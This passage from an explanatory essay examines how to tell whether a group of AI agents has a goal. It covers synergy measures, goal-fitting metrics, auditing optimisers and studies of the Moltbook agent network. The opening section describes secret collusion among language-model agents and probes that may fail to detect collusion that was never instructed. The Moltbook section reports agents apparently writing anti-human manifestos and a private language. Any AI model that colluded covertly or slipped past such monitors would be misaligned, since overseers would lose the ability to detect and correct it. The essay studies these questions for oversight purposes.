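Asking a group's members, or examining what they store, can reveal the group's goal only if the members have that information. An agent in the bar problem could report the reward it had received for each night, but not that the designer was maximising the total value of the nights. Examining hidden unit B would reveal even less, since nothing it received identified the task.

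Examining members can also turn up a goal that they aren't pursuing. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show that probes for secret collusion, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, mostly detect whether an agent has been instructed to collude, not whether it has decided to. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) combine readings from all the agents in a group. However, probes trained on agents instructed to collude transferred only partly to other environments, so they may miss collusion that arises without instructions.

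### Information that no part carries alone

Suppose two people each flip a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins differ (an "exclusive or"). Someone who sees only one coin learns nothing about the lamp, because the other coin is equally likely to match or differ, but someone who sees both knows whether the lamp is on. The pair therefore carries one bit of information about the lamp that neither coin carries alone. Researchers call such information synergy.

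Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that nobody should call a group more than the sum of its parts without evidence of synergy. Their method divides the information that two sources carry about a target into what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy) and what only the pair provides (synergy). It follows that

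synergy = I(both) − I(first) − I(second) + redundancy,

where I is the number of bits a source provides about the target. For the coins this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If both sources were copies of the lamp's switch, it would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

For a group that changes over time, the target can be its future. One test calculates

score = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V describes the whole, such as the group's total error, and Xₖ is the state of part k. A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do when their separate contributions are added up. The test can miss synergy in groups with a lot of redundancy, because it subtracts the same information once for every part that carries it. If ten agents always show the same bit and never change it, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

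A full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and nearly 8 million for six, so analysts usually look at pairs. They can miss patterns that appear only when three or more members are considered together.

### A guessing game with feedback only to the group

Riedl had already tried these measures in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know how many agents there were or what the others had guessed.

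Suppose ten agents each propose a number, and the target for the total is 124. If every agent proposes 12, the total is 120, and if they all switch to 13, it is 130. Agents that react identically will go back and forth between the two. To reach the target, six must stay at 12 while four move to 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and some advice on guessing. In the second, each also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, they had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

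Groups in all three conditions showed some synergy. But the current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when agents were instructed to think about others. These groups also had the most consistent differences between agents, with some regularly guessing higher than others. Riedl concludes that only this instruction produced complementary roles directed at the goal.

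The instruction told agents to complement the group, so they may simply have been following it. It also didn't significantly raise the success rate. In a repeat with Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups succeeded 60% of the time with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the added instruction. Every prompt also told the agents that their goal was to help the group reach the number, so the experiment can't show whether the measures would detect a goal that the members don't know.

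The finding also depends on the baseline. Riedl repeated the synergy test with a finer division of the guesses and two ways of removing patterns that need no coordination. The table gives p-values, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of synergy:

| Condition | After removing each agent's trend over time | After removing the behaviour of simulated agents that don't coordinate |
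|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two methods give opposite answers. Riedl prefers the second because it removes more of what agents would do by following the feedback independently. That is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

A good baseline matters because the measured synergy can be positive even when there is none. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each keeps repeating its own random bit. Each bit provides 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, and together they provide 2. A common formula sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which is 1 here, although the agents' bits are unrelated. The calculated synergy is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Riedl used this formula as a check and called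 it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but overestimating redundancy raises the synergy in the equation above.

Even real synergy doesn't show that a system has a goal. The coins and the lamp have as much synergy as two bits can have about a third, but they have no goal. A group that achieves its goal perfectly may also show no synergy. Once the senders on the shared network link have settled at a total rate of 10, the total never changes, so nothing can provide information about its next value. An observer would have to disturb the link to find out that something was holding the rate there.

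Synergy may be more useful for deciding where to look. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment on the attention heads of language models, which are components that combine information from different parts of a text. Disabling the heads with the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks much more than disabling those with the most redundancy.

### Fitting a goal to behaviour

Another approach is to ask which goal best predicts what the group does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes can give the correct direction a probability of 0.8, instead of 0.5. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse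 actually does:

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

If the goal is unknown, a program can search for the one that best predicts behaviour, but it may find the wrong one. In one test, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares on a grid. The agent always went to the nearest ones, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the real goal did.

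The observer also has to choose what the goal could be about. If it could be about the agent's own actions, anything with fixed behaviour gets the highest possible score, because its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving that way. If the observer leaves out the thing the agent is trying to affect, the score may be misleadingly low. The measure can treat a group's combined choices as one set of decisions, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The calculation also requires trying out other behaviour in the same environment, so records of what the group did are not enough.

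A small example shows why disturbances matter. Ten taxis, each run by its own program, serve a station where 60 passengers arrive per hour and a hospital where 40 do. Each taxi can take ten passengers per hour. Station trips pay £10 and hospital trips £15. Every evening, six taxis go to the station and four to the hospital. This split is consistent with either of two objectives for the fleet, earning the most money or keeping the longer queue as short as possible.

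| Taxis in service | At the station and the hospital | Fares per hour | Passengers added to the longer queue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 5 | £1,100 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | £1,200 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | £1,050 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | £800 | 40 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | £750 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 and 2 | £700 | 20 |

With ten taxis, the fleet would send six to the station under either objective, so an observer couldn't tell the objectives apart even after a year of ordinary evenings. If the observer takes four taxis off the road, a fleet that maximises fares will send two of the remaining six to the station, and a fleet that minimises the longer queue will send four.

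Suppose four go to the station. This rules out fares as the explanation, but the fleet may have a fixed habit of sending about 60% of its taxis there. Such a habit would also restore the usual split after somebody moved a taxi, so the recovery may have nothing to do with passengers. To check, the observer can return all ten taxis to service and arrange for 60 passengers per hour at the hospital and 40 at the station. A fleet that minimises the longer queue will now send six taxis to the hospital, whereas one with the fixed habit will still send four. Each disturbance rules out only the explanations that predict a different result, and there may always be another explanation that the observer hasn't thought of.

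Most real groups are harder to experiment on than simulated ones. The voting simulation in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* relied on repeatedly changing what individual citizens wanted and recalculating the result, which nobody could do with an actual country.

An observer may also mistake a conflict between the members' goals for a goal of the whole. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a beach road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car that has it to itself and 0 to each if both take it. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. Someone who sees only the traffic jam might think that the pair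 wants to be together, or that one of the cars is disobeying its passenger.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure how closely each agent's preferences match those of the person it acts for (individual alignment) and how closely the agents' preferences match one another's (collective alignment). They measure capabilities separately, because agents with similar preferences can still be bad at working together. In randomly generated games, alignment was much easier to estimate than capabilities, which required observations of the agents both alone and together. The method also requires knowing what each outcome is worth to every agent and every person, and an outsider rarely has that information.

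### Looking at the optimiser instead

If a group has a central optimiser, an auditor may be able to find the objective from the optimiser's records with less work than any test of the group would take. In the small version of the bar problem, the auditor needs only the list of difference rewards for one night and doesn't have to examine any agents. The rewards are 0.607 for a lone guest, 0.129 for each of two guests and −0.066 for each of three. Each reward is the amount that one more guest adds to the value of the night, so adding them up gives a value of 0.607 with one guest, 0.736 with two and 0.67 with three. The designer's objective is evidently highest with two guests.

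An orchestrator's messages can reveal just as much. Each of 300 sub-agents may see only a harmless piece of the work, but an auditor who reads the original request and all the instructions can see how the pieces fit together.

The auditor needs the right records, though. In the stag hunt, the mediator promises to pay anyone who hunts a stag alone, but it soon has no payments to make. A list of payments would therefore show very little, and the auditor would have to see the promise itself. Moonshot's extra rewards for creating sub-agents shrank to zero during training, so the final settings wouldn't show that the rewards had existed.

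Even complete records may not contain the objective. For example, the program that prices the shared network link has no record of the total value its prices maximise. If the records do include a score, they may not show why somebody wants it raised. The payments to crowd workers in Project Maven would have shown that somebody wanted accurate labels, but not that the labels were for a military drone programme.

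A whole can also do something its score didn't reward. An auditor who read only the score would have expected Mordvintsev's early automata to form a lizard and stop, but the lizard kept growing.

This approach does not work for a flock, which has no optimiser, and it is hard to apply when a company keeps its records secret or when many people are steering different members at once.

### Moltbook

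Many people were steering the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion with crustacean symbols, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. To many observers, this large group of machines seemed to have acquired aims of its own.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. An agent left to itself on the usual software becomes active at regular intervals of four hours or more, but a person can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4.

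Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests that they ran by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement, and the rest were unclear. None of the six most famous phenomena started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li traced four to accounts that showed signs of human involvement and one to the platform's own design, but the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, sometimes less than a second apart.

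An accidental disturbance occurred when the site shut down for about 44 hours after a security breach and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above their share overall. Li takes this to confirm that irregular timing indicates human involvement. It is good evidence that these agents had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or request the posts. Another check didn't support Li's interpretation, as agents with irregular timing were no more likely to post promotional material or show other signs of human direction in their text.

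Other researchers looked for patterns in the public record. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses over 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents and finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others. Enforcing a norm is closer to pursuing a goal than sharing a habit is, because enforcement can bring back the norm after someone breaks it. But these studies can't show how much of this behaviour came from the agents' owners. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop, which is hard to reconcile with Li's results. Li also cites security researchers who found that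 about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time.

All these studies used posts, comments, votes and timestamps, none of which show what an owner told an agent to do. The shutdown was also a poor test of whether the group had a goal, because it interrupted everything at once and 75.4% of the agents that had seemed autonomous never came back. A better test, which only the company running the site could have tried, would be to delete every post about the crustacean religion, keep the owners from intervening and see whether the agents founded it again.
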